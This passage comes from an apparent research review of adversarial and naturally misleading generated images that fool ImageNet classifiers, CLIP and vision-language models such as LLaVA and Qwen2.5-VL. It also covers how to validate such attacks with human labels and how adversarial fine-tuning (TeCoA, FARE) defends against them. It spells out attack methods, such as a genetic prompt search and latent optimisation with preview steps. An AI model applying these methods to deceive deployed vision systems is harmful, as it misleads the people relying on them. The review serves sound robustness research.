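VENOM fooled ResNet-50 with 99.2% of 2,330 pictures. The attack transferred to Inception-v3 in 50.4% of cases and to a vision transformer in 35.0%. Some of this apparent transfer is probably ordinary error, since ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of pictures from the same prompts before any attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say that unless people remove the corrupted images, success on the surrogate model, ResNet-50, is the only reliable measure in their test.

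*DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) treats the task as sampling from a posterior distribution, the distribution of realistic pictures that also meet the attacker's conditions. The diffusion model provides the prior, its learned estimate of which pictures are realistic. An adversarial constraint favours pictures that fool the victim model, and a reconstruction constraint adapts the method to different attack scenarios. The paper reports a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer than earlier methods on ImageNet.

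### Looking ahead before each step

NatADiff estimates the clean picture in a single step, which is inaccurate when the latent is still mostly noise. A change that fools the victim model in this estimate may have little effect on the finished picture. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called InSUR.

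At each noise level, InSUR previews the finished image by taking up to four large denoising steps. It computes the victim's loss on the preview, adjusts the current latent to increase that loss, and then takes one normal, small step. In a test with a vision transformer as the surrogate, the average success rate rose from 43.3% without the extra preview steps to 54.7% with one and 60.1% with four.

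InSUR also generates an unattacked picture from the same noise and keeps the attacked latent within a fixed L2 distance of that picture's latent. This restores a distance limit, but the reference is a picture the attacker generated rather than an existing photograph. The prompt has less influence near the edges, which leaves more freedom to alter the background. In some examples, the attack added fog around a castle or changed the light on a jellyfish.

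The unattacked picture also makes the scoring fairer. Hu and colleagues count only cases where the victim model labels that picture correctly, and report the share of these in which the attack makes the label wrong. This removes the baseline problem in NatADiff's results.

If an attacker generates an image of a great white shark and the classifier labels it "tiger shark", the error may not matter much. Hu and colleagues therefore also grouped ImageNet's classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and ran a harder test in which the wrong label must fall outside the group. The table gives average success rates on six ImageNet classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

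| Attack | Any wrong class | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% |

InSUR lost 14 points on the harder test, so confusions between closely related classes account for some of its success. AdvDiff's average of 4.9% is hard to reconcile with other studies. The six classifiers include its surrogate, ResNet-50, so AdvDiff can't have fooled that model more than about 29% of the time. Dai and colleagues reported 99.8%, and Collins's and Kuurila-Zhang's groups each obtained nearly 99% or more with their own versions. The version in this test was evidently much weaker, so InSUR's lead over it is uninformative.

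Hu and colleagues also used the preview steps to generate 3D objects, optimising each one to fool ResNet-50 from many camera angles. The relative success rate was 92.2% with the preview and 45.1% without it. But ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked objects, so the 92.2% applies to a small, selected share of them.

### A test on CLIP

In their CLIP experiment, Hu and colleagues generated pictures of four kinds of vehicle, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder as the surrogate. They then tested the pictures on that encoder, five other OpenAI CLIP encoders, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Each model had to classify each picture as a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus.

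| Model | Without preview steps | With preview steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 10.5% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 16.2% | 35.1% |

The average score for the five other CLIP encoders rose from 18% to 47%. The attack transferred to the two vision transformers as well as the ResNets, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate's architecture. Since the scores exclude vehicles that a model mislabelled without the attack, they are better evidence of transfer than the raw error rates for NatADiff and VENOM.

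The sample appears to be very small, though, because the percentages fit a set of about 40 pictures (97.5% is 39 out of 40, and 35.1% is 13 out of 37). At that size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The improvement across all five encoders is too consistent to dismiss, but the rise for LLaVA may be only four extra pictures, and the sample is too small to show whether LLaVA is harder to fool than Qwen.

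Choosing among four vehicles is also a narrow test of zero-shot classification. A model choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has many more ways to be wrong, so attacks could succeed more often there. But police cars and taxis share most of their features, so an attack can blend them more easily than a tiger and a roll of toilet paper. The true label comes from the prompt and the unattacked picture, so a police car that had come to look like a taxi would still count as a successful attack.

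## Which scene descriptions produce images that CLIP gets wrong?

Descriptions that put an everyday object in an unusual place, or make it from an unusual material, sometimes produce images that CLIP gets wrong. In a large test of such images, though, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled about 94% to 96% correctly. Some of its wrong labels relate to the setting, such as "swimming trunks" for a bench in a swimming pool. Others result from class names of several words, such as "waffle iron" for a waffle.

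The methods below change only the inputs to the image generator, not the generator or its denoising steps. Two search over ordinary words, so they need no gradients and produce descriptions that people can read. A third adjusts the prompt embedding and the starting noise.

### Every object in every setting

To build a test set of difficult images, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, paired 113 object classes with long lists of backgrounds, textures and materials. Stable Diffusion drew each pair from one of three templates:

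| Change | Options | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | "A backpack in the wheat field" |
| Texture | 47 | "A knitted backpack" |
| Material | 32 | "A backpack made of leather" |

This gives 61,811 combinations. The object named in the prompt serves as the true label. CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly labelled 95.8% of the images with varied backgrounds, 94.0% of those with varied textures and 93.8% of those with varied materials, but only 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. One likely reason for the gap is that a generated image usually shows a single, typical-looking object in the middle.

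Zhang and colleagues ran four surrogate models on this pool of images and kept only those that all four mislabelled. The surrogates were three CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a version of it that takes larger images, and one with a ResNet-50 encoder) and an ordinary ResNet-50. After people removed unsuitable images, 4,835 remained: 3,764 with varied backgrounds, 498 with varied textures and 573 with varied materials. For example, ViT-L/14 labels a plunger standing on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a painted ladle as a mixing bowl.

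The final set contains about 18 images for each material on the list, 11 for each texture and 8 for each background. If every combination started with the same number of images, unusual materials caused shared errors about twice as often as unusual backgrounds.

### Why 21.9% is not a typical failure rate

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four models that Zhang and colleagues didn't use for the selection.

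| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The set includes only images that all four surrogates got wrong. If ViT-B/16 made its mistakes independently of theirs, its accuracy on the set would be close to its accuracy on the whole pool. Its score of 21.9% therefore reflects how much its mistakes overlap with those of the surrogates.

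ImageNet-D also contains at most about 4% of the images Zhang and colleagues generated. They used another 111,098, all labelled correctly by the surrogates, in a separate training experiment. ViT-B/16 mislabelled 78% of ImageNet-D, or at most about 3% of all the generated images. It presumably got some of the discarded images wrong too, but its accuracy on the full set isn't reported.

Selecting real photographs in the same way lowers accuracy further. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the ImageNet photographs that the surrogates all mislabelled, ViT-B/16 scored 11.1%. Some of those photographs probably have wrong labels, since selecting for shared mistakes would tend to pick up labelling errors. Even so, a score as low as 21.9% doesn't require strange scenes or a diffusion model.

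Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should have made the set especially hard for other CLIP models. But CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 9 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-101, even though their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same. CLIP therefore probably does have an advantage on unusual scenes.

ViT-B/32 did 10 points better than ViT-B/16 on unusual textures, although it is the weaker model on ImageNet. This fits the finding by Tu and colleagues that ViT-B/32 relies more on shape. How the images were selected may also explain the gap, since ViT-B/16 may make more of the same mistakes as the surrogates.

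LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.0% on ImageNet-D, but its test was much easier. It chose between two names, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest, so guessing would score about 50%.

### Do backgrounds still matter for newer encoders?

Because the object's appearance also varies between ImageNet-D images, the dataset alone can't show whether the background caused an error. Removing the background tests this more directly. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to outline each object, then classified the objects separately. One of their methods crops the picture to the object and fills the rest with grey. With masks, SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, scored 78.5% on ImageNet-D's background images. Masks also improved results on four other sets of images with misleading backgrounds or objects.

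The 78.5% is not an estimate of how SigLIP would perform in normal use. The method has to decide which outlined object is the main one, and one of the two rules that Rubinstein and colleagues tested uses the true label. They recommend that rule only for diagnosis. SigLIP also wasn't one of the surrogate models used to select ImageNet-D's images, so the selection targeted its mistakes less directly than CLIP's.

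CLIP shows the same dependence on backgrounds with real photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a 2024 collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. One part shows animals in their usual habitat, and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. On average, CLIP does reasonably well on the first part and significantly worse on the second. Flaws in generated images can't explain this difference, because the photographs are real. But an animal in an unusual place may also have an unusual pose or be harder to see, so the background may not explain the whole difference.

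*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses a more controlled design. It places objects from 33 classes, including African elephants and warplanes, on the same set of backgrounds, which includes water, snow, forest and desert. Because it keeps all the results instead of selecting difficult images, researchers can directly compare a model's accuracy across backgrounds.

### Evolving a prompt

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for combinations of changes, whereas ImageNet-D changes one thing at a time. Their prompt template has blanks for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The animal stays fixed, and the rest of the template specifies that it faces forward and fills most of the scene. The weather blank has eight options, including "sunny" and "humid". A completed prompt might describe two green dogs, dressed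 in clothes and stretching, on a foggy day.

The search gives each prompt p a fitness score:

F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 · SEM(p)

ASR is the attack success rate on the prompt's images. SEM is CLIP's cosine similarity between an image and a plain description, such as "a photo of a cat". SEM is meant to keep the animal recognisable.

A genetic algorithm then improves the prompts:

1. Fill in 20 prompts with random words.
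2. Generate images from each prompt and calculate its fitness.
3. Choose pairs of prompts as parents, favouring those with high fitness, and make each child by taking every word from one parent or the other.
4. Give each word a 1% chance of changing to another option for the same blank.
5. Choose which prompts survive, again favouring high fitness.
6. Pick two words at random from the least fit prompt and delete them from the lists of options.

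Steps 2 to 6 repeat for eight generations. The deletions reduce the number of images the attacker needs. In runs that stopped once the success rate passed 70%, they cut queries from 201 to 127. But they can also remove a useful word that happened to be in a weak prompt.

The SEM term has little weight in this formula. With eight images per prompt, one more mislabelled image raises the fitness by 0.125. CLIP's cosines rarely exceed 0.4, so the SEM term adds at most about 0.04. A prompt with seven mislabelled images will therefore beat one with six, however little its images resemble the animal. Yet when ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the intended animal, the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the SEM term and 3.3 without it. Such a large difference is hard to explain if the formula works as described.

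### Which words recur?

Zhu and colleagues mainly attacked an ordinary ResNet-101, testing one version trained on ImageNet and another trained further on the experiment's ten animals. They used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make 160 images per animal for each kind of prompt. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, chooses a few prompts that together cover many combinations of words. The table gives attack success rates.

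| Prompts | Trained on ImageNet | Further trained on ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, such as "an image of dog" | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.7% | 85.7% |

Random words already cause many errors, but the prompts found by the search cause many more. For chickens, random words fooled the ImageNet-trained model on 3.0% of images, and the evolved prompts fooled it on 77.2%. The search selects descriptions rather than finished images, and Midjourney then generates new images from them, so these figures don't have the same selection problem as ImageNet-D. The 84.7% figure therefore estimates how often the selected descriptions fool ResNet-101.

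However, some of the images may not show a recognisable animal. When Zhu and colleagues used a ConvNeXt classifier for the search, that model misclassified the images 77% of the time and a vision transformer did so 88% of the time. Either the scenes were difficult for any classifier, or the animals were hard to make out.

Across 198 mislabelled images from the most successful prompts, "green" appeared in 61.0% of the prompts, "stretching" in 53.3%, "two" in 50.5%, "foggy" in 46.3%, "wearing clothes" in 38.1%, and "humid" and "wearing a pair of glasses" in 35.5% each. There were eight kinds of weather to choose from, so "foggy" would appear only 12.5% of the time by chance.

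A genetic algorithm can also make a harmless word common. If a successful early prompt contains both "green" and "humid", its descendants tend to inherit both, even if only "green" causes errors. With 20 prompts of seven blanks each and a 1% chance of changing each word, only one or two words mutate per generation, so mutation rarely separates the pair. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new prompts with the common words. Midjourney generated 48 images from them, and ResNet-101 mislabelled 72.9%. This confirms that the words cause errors as a group, but not that each one has an effect.

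They also tested real photographs, which they found by searching Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day". ResNet-101 mislabelled 42.0% of these 50 photographs, compared with 14.0% of another 50 found using randomly chosen words. That difference (21 errors against 7) is too large to put down to chance, although the two sets may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the picture the animal fills. Fog and stretching therefore seem to cause errors in real photographs too.

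These experiments used CLIP only to compute the SEM score, not as a model under attack. The score slightly favours images that CLIP matches with the correct animal, which works against finding images it gets wrong. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It repeated the prompt search with a newer generator and found that CLIP labelled only 38.25% of the images correctly, while the newer SigLIP 2 did better.

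### Searching for disagreement

Word lists can only reveal errors that involve the listed words. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, removed this limit by searching for images on which two classifiers disagree. One was a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, and the other was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. For a class y, such as "waffle iron", the search maximises

p_CLIP(y | x) − p_ConvNeXt(y | x)

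where x is the generated image. If CLIP gives "waffle iron" a probability of 0.9 and ConvNeXt gives it 0.1, the score is 0.8. An image that both models confidently call a waffle iron scores close to zero, so the search moves away from typical examples of the class.

DiG-IN starts with the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron" and random noise. It then adjusts the starting latent, the encoded prompt and the encoded empty prompt, with separate versions of the two prompts for each of the 25 denoising steps. Adversarial Content Attack used a rough approximation of the gradient to save memory, but DiG-IN computes the exact gradient and saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all. Like NatADiff, it averages the score over altered copies of the image, in this case 16 random crops with a little added noise.

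The search found four errors with a common pattern:

| What the image shows | CLIP's label |
|---|---|
| A waffle | "waffle iron" |
| A stone arch bridge | "steel arch bridge" |
| A spoon on a wooden table | "wooden spoon" |
| The words "space bar" in front of outer space | "space bar" |

Replacing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to similar images, so the errors don't depend on which model CLIP was compared with.

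In these images, CLIP names an object that isn't there, rather than failing to recognise the object shown, as it does in ImageNet-D. Other classifiers also name absent objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues kept the words "stop sign" in their prompts but asked for the wrong shape, colour, text and pattern. Ordinary classifiers still labelled at least 47% of the images as stop signs, although some of those images may have shown realistic stop signs because the generator didn't follow the whole prompt.

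The waffle is a weaker example of an error than the bridge. ImageNet has no class for waffles, and CLIP's label, "waffle iron", was arguably the closest option. But CLIP labeled the stone arch bridge "steel arch bridge", which is wrong because ImageNet's "viaduct" class covers stone arch bridges.

### Checking the errors on real photographs

Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for matching photographs and found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors. The waffle result was less clear because some waffles also fooled ConvNeXt, and only a few photographs fitted the "space bar" pattern. Their search tool relies on CLIP embeddings, so it tends to return pictures that CLIP already associates with phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge". The results therefore show that the errors occur in real photographs, but not how often.

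ImageNet's validation photographs provide a better estimate for the bridges, because they were chosen without regard to whether CLIP classified them correctly. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge", though this is only seven of the class's 50 photographs.

Augustin and colleagues then edited some of the mislabelled photographs just enough for CLIP to classify them as viaducts. The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch. CLIP seems to separate the two classes by that shape, even when the bridge is clearly made of stone.

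### Why the wording is the likely cause

ConvNeXt was trained on labelled photographs of waffle irons. Zero-shot CLIP relies only on the embedding of the class name, and the word "waffle" can shift that embedding towards pictures of waffles. CLIP then predicts "waffle iron" if no other class on the list matches the picture better. The same reasoning fits the other three errors, where the picture matches some of the words in the class name but not the object that the full name describes.

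The comparison with ConvNeXt doesn't prove this, because the two models also have different image encoders and training data. A better test would keep CLIP's image encoder and replace only the text. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *From What to How* on four sizes of CLIP model, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14.

They first split CLIP's image embeddings into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable feature. For each class, they measured how much each component usually contributes to the match between image and class name. They then looked for images of other things in which a component contributed far more than usual. This revealed more than 220 failure cases of four types:

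- words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- writing in the picture
- misleading visual cues that often accompany a class

For each case, Dreyer and colleagues measured how reliably true images of the class scored above the misleading ones, using either the class name or a simple classifier trained on the same image embeddings. Class names did significantly worse than the classifier when the wording was ambiguous or the picture contained writing, and better when the problem was a misleading visual cue. The image embeddings therefore contain information that would prevent some of the wording errors, but classifying by class name doesn't use it. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because they found many of the misleading images by looking for errors that class names caused.

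Larger models did better but still made these errors. More detailed prompts also helped, especially with images that contained text, but simple templates helped less with words that have several meanings.

### Which errors can each search find?

ImageNet-D and the prompt search can measure how often a description leads to an error, provided that the images are counted before anyone filters them. But they can only test descriptions built from words that someone has already put on a list. A list of backgrounds, textures and materials would not have revealed the waffle error, which comes from the class name rather than the scene. DiG-IN found that error without a list, but it needs gradients from both classifiers and produces examples rather than failure rates.

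The methods are therefore most useful together. DiG-IN suggested that CLIP confuses stone and steel bridges, and a count on ordinary viaduct photographs then gave an error rate of 14%. ImageNet-D's errors could be checked the same way, by taking or collecting photographs of benches near swimming pools and counting how many CLIP mislabels.

Users of a zero-shot classifier may be able to correct a wording error without retraining by rewording the class names or adding "waffle" to the list. New names are less likely to help when the background dominates the image embedding. Users then have to remove the background, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, or use a different encoder.

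## How do we know the image still shows its original object?

The only reliable way to find out is to show people the attacked image and ask them what it is. Results vary widely. People saw the intended class in 91% of judgements of NatADiff's images. In another test, a search through Stable Diffusion's latents produced 87 images that were meant to show teddy bears and fooled a classifier, but people confirmed a teddy bear in only 46 of them.

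Without a check that the image still shows a cat, a program that compares CLIP's answer with the generation prompt counts "dog" as an error even when the attack has turned the cat into a dog.

### Correcting a success rate

Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 images and the model's label differs from the intended one on 800 of them, a success rate of 80%. People look at those 800 images and reject the intended label on a quarter of them. That leaves 600 valid successes:

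valid success = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

This 60% is a share of all the generated images, so an attacker can use it to estimate how many generated images will be usable. To calculate the model's error rate on valid images, people also have to label the images that didn't fool the model. If they accept the intended label on all 200 of those, the error rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) provides human labels that allow the first correction. The researchers started from generated images that a classifier labelled correctly and used a genetic algorithm to change the latent until the classifier's label changed. Two crowd workers then chose what each image showed, with extra options for images that didn't fit the task. The table covers Stable Diffusion with the larger of two step sizes.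 Its last column divides the number of images that kept their original label, as judged by the workers, by the number that fooled the classifier.

| Intended content | Fooled the classifier | Judged valid for the task | Kept the intended label | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
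| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The uncorrected success rate is 100% in every row. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because images counted as failures when the two workers disagreed about their validity. Smaller steps didn't reliably preserve the object, since they raised the corrected rate to 92% for pizzas but lowered it to 45% for teddy bears. None of the classifiers was CLIP, and the search was cruder than most diffusion attacks, so these percentages can't be applied directly to the attacks on CLIP.

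Correcting for invalid images matters more for better models. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a finding by Riccio and Tonella that error-causing images are more likely to be invalid when the system under test is good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images have lost their object, and two models both correctly reject the original label for all 50. If the weaker model also mislabels 200 of the other 950 images, the invalid images make up 20% of its apparent errors, compared with 83% for the stronger model if it mislabels only 10.

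### What automatic scores miss

For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed how research on unrestricted attacks checks its images. Many papers didn't assess image quality at all. Others, including those that introduced ColorFool, Adversarial Content Attack and DiffAttack, relied on automatic scores. Four common scores have different blind spots:

- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches at the same positions in two images. Turning an object lowers the score even though the object is the same, while repainting a few important details may hardly affect it.
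- **LPIPS** measures how much an image's features have changed, but not whether the change affects the class. A small distance can't rule out that the attacker altered the markings that distinguish two species.
- **Inception Score** is high when an ImageNet classifier is confident about each image and its answers cover many classes. It ignores the intended labels, so swapping all the cats and dogs in a collection would leave it unchanged.
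- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** also ignores the intended labels, so it would miss the same swap.

In NatADiff, Collins and colleagues gave the mixed prompt so much weight that the true object sometimes disappeared. Even so, the Inception Score improved from 26.0 to 32.0, and the FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs from 66.5 to 61.7.

### Why CLIP can't certify its own errors

The top label from the CLIP model under attack can't show whether an image still contains its original object, even though CLIP seems convenient for this check because it can compare an image with any description. Every successful attack would fail the check, since a picture of a dog that CLIP labels "cat" would be judged to no longer show a dog. In the notation f(x) ≠ o(x), using CLIP as the oracle replaces o with f, and no image can satisfy f(x) ≠ f(x).

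A researcher could instead require a minimum similarity to the correct description, such as a cosine of 0.23 with "a photo of a cat". An image of a cat in fog might score 0.24 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", so it would pass the check and still fool CLIP. But an image of a dog with a slightly catlike face could get the same two scores, so the scores can't show which image CLIP has misclassified.

Checking the image with a different CLIP model helps only if the attack doesn't fool that model too, and InSUR's images often fooled CLIP encoders that the attacker hadn't used.

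CLIP is also easy to mislead when it judges similarity between images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick which of two images people had judged more similar to a reference image. Ordinary CLIP models matched the human choice 82% to 87% of the time. After an attack that changed each pixel value of the reference by at most 4/255, this fell to 0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

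Robust CLIP models agreed with people more often, 87% to 92% of the time without an attack and 65% to 82% with one, so they are probably better than ordinary CLIP for checking whether an image still shows its original object. However, the test covered only small pixel changes, and picking the more similar of two images is a different task from naming the object in one.

CLIP is more useful for checking attacks on other models than attacks on itself. Zhu and colleagues used it to check attacks on ResNet-101, but the best evidence that the animals in the images stayed recognisable came from volunteers' ratings.

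### What did the human judges have to answer?

Human checks also differ in what they establish, because researchers have asked people different questions.

| Study | Judges | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (ImageNet-D) | 679 | Can you recognise the named object, or could this be used as one? | 91.09% agreement |
| Collins and colleagues (NatADiff) | 22 | Does the image show the true class, the wrong class or neither? | 91% true, 7% wrong, 2% neither |
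| Maryam and colleagues | 364 | Which class does the image show? | 4% to 86% kept the label in the table above |
| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | Does the image look real or modified? | All six attacks failed the realism test |

Graduate students first checked the images in ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues then sent each image in a sample to ten crowd workers for assessment. They hid an obvious match, an obvious mismatch and repeated images in the sample as tests, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed.

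The workers saw the intended class name and answered yes or no to each part of the question. A yes to either part was enough for the image to pass. This standard is generous, because someone who agrees that a strange object could be a chair might not have called it a chair without seeing the name. The question about use is even more lenient. A bucket can serve as a waste bin, so an image of a bucket could pass as a bin, and CLIP's answer, "bucket", would count as an error.

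The labels that workers disputed can't explain most of the errors. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabels 78% of ImageNet-D. Even if the 9% disagreement came entirely from wrong labels, and each one counted as a CLIP error, the other errors would make up 69% of the set. This calculation doesn't cover wrong labels that workers accepted.

Collins and colleagues showed each participant 60 images. They drew these from 148 easily recognised classes because untrained people struggle with fine distinctions such as dog breeds. Participants didn't name the true class in 9% of their answers, which is close to the 10% the researchers cite for AdvDiff on handwritten digits. The share could be higher for ImageNet's other 852 classes.

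NatADiff's transfer rate with similar targets is 64.3%. If 9% of all its images had lost their true class, the corrected rate would be between 55.3%, if every invalid image had counted as a success, and 64.3%, if none had. Multiplying 64.3% by 0.91 gives 58.5%, but this assumes that invalid images fool the other classifiers as often as valid ones do.

Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks, including Natural Color Fool, and three diffusion attacks, including DiffAttack and Adversarial Content Attack. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The real photographs averaged only 0.92 in the first experiment, so the researchers compared attacked images with real ones instead of expecting a perfect score. An attack passed if there was statistical evidence that the two averages differed by no more than 0.2,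 and none of the six did.

This doesn't make the images invalid, since people still call a purple lemon a lemon even though it looks edited. An attacker who replaced a photograph of a cat with a real photograph of a dog would score very well on realism, even though the object had changed. The definition in *SCOOTER* requires that people give the image the same label and don't notice the change, but the ratings test only whether they notice.

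The study also tested GPT-4o, which other researchers have used to rate relit and wrinkled images. GPT-4o consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, so Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a preliminary screen.

### Images without one clear answer

NatADiff's prompts name both classes, so an image might show a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper. A classifier that outputs "toilet paper" has correctly identified an object in that image. The human study had no option for "both", so if a participant chose "tiger", the image would have looked like a valid attack. Collins and colleagues set the weight of the mixed prompt to 0.2 because they found no double or swapped objects when they inspected images at that setting. Participants still saw the wrong class in 7% of cases.

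Other images are damaged. For example, the NatADiff images built against ViT-H with random targets had artefacts that inflated the success rate. Their Inception Score was 15.3, compared with 31.9 for images with similar targets. The human study by Collins and colleagues used only images built against ResNet-50, so it can't show how much the artefacts inflated the rate.

In heavy rain or fog, the object may be present but hard to see. At the strongest setting of the rain attack's first stage, the rain layer makes up 70% of each pixel's value, leaving 30% of the original contrast between object and background. In the second stage, areas far from any lamp lose half their brightness, which would reduce the contrast to 15% of the original. At that level, a viewer might still recognise a large bus but not a distant bird.

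If people can't tell what an image shows, it has no true label for the model to get wrong. Human judges therefore need a "can't tell" option. They should also see only the attacked image, since the original would reveal the answer.

### What a sound report would contain

A report should include human labels for a random sample of attacked images, whether or not they fooled the model. People can't easily choose from 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Maryam and colleagues offered the intended class, eight classes that the classifier often predicted, and options for other objects. Adding "more than one of these" and "can't tell" would cover the difficult cases. The report should give both the share of all images that fool the model while still showing the intended object, and the model's error rate on images that still show it.

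Checking that the image still shows its original object also requires a baseline without the attack. For images generated from noise, the baseline is a set of images made from the same prompts and starting noise, but without guidance towards a wrong label. For edited photographs, it is the same photographs passed through the diffusion model without the adversarial change. The NatADiff results do not include such a baseline.

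Finally, the report should compare the attack with a random search that gets the same number of tries. In the VENOM study, ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, if every class were equally difficult, someone who generated five pictures without an attack would get at least one mislabelled picture 81% of the time (1 − 0.72⁵). NatADiff also gets five tries, but it has to produce one particular wrong label.

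People should also label the images from the baseline and the random search, because a search that keeps only images that CLIP mislabels would tend to collect the ones in which Stable Diffusion drew the wrong object.

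## Does adversarial fine-tuning against small pixel changes protect CLIP?

Adversarial fine-tuning gives CLIP substantial protection against small pixel changes and some protection against larger ones. An attack at 4/255 lowers standard CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 0.0%, while fine-tuned versions keep 17% to 44%. But the fine-tuned models did worse than standard CLIP on difficult real photographs, and adversarial patches fooled them about as often as they fooled undefended models.

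A brief literature search found no study that ran a colour, lighting or diffusion attack directly on TeCoA or FARE, the two best-known robust versions of CLIP, but the search was too limited to rule one out. The available evidence comes from unattacked photographs, other kinds of pixel attack, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### How TeCoA and FARE train the encoder

TeCoA and FARE are both forms of adversarial training. Each training step attacks a batch of images by changing their pixels within a fixed limit, then adjusts the weights of CLIP's image encoder so that the attack does less damage. Neither method changes the text encoder.

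TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses labelled images. For each training image x with correct class y, it lowers the worst loss within the budget ε:

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(y | z)

Here z is the attacked image, and p(y | z) is the probability CLIP gives the correct class when choosing among the text embeddings of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. If the correct class is "cat" and an attack reduces its probability from 95% to 5%, the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.0.

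Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. It fits the encoder to one fixed list of class names, which can distort how the encoder represents anything not on the list. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This harms systems such as LLaVA, which use the whole embedding.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It lowers

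max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the new image encoder and φ₀ is the original one. The new embedding of the attacked image should be as close as possible to the original embedding of the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping these embeddings close also preserves CLIP's scores. If they are a distance d apart, the cosine with any text differs by at most 2d / ‖φ₀(x)‖. Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and d is 0.07. Each cosine can then change by at most 0.014, so a lead of 0.03 for "cat" over "dog" shrinks by at most 0.028 and the label stays the same.

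FARE's objective also preserves the original CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP mislabels an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly, FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the embedding that caused the error. This objective therefore gives no reason to expect better results on natural adversarial examples. TeCoA could correct some of these errors because it uses the true labels, but it learns only from ImageNet photographs and slightly altered copies of them.

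### Results within the budget

Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model with a budget of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the larger ViT-L/14 with both methods at 2/255 and 4/255, using two passes through ImageNet and ten attack steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the training budget after each method's name. The last two columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

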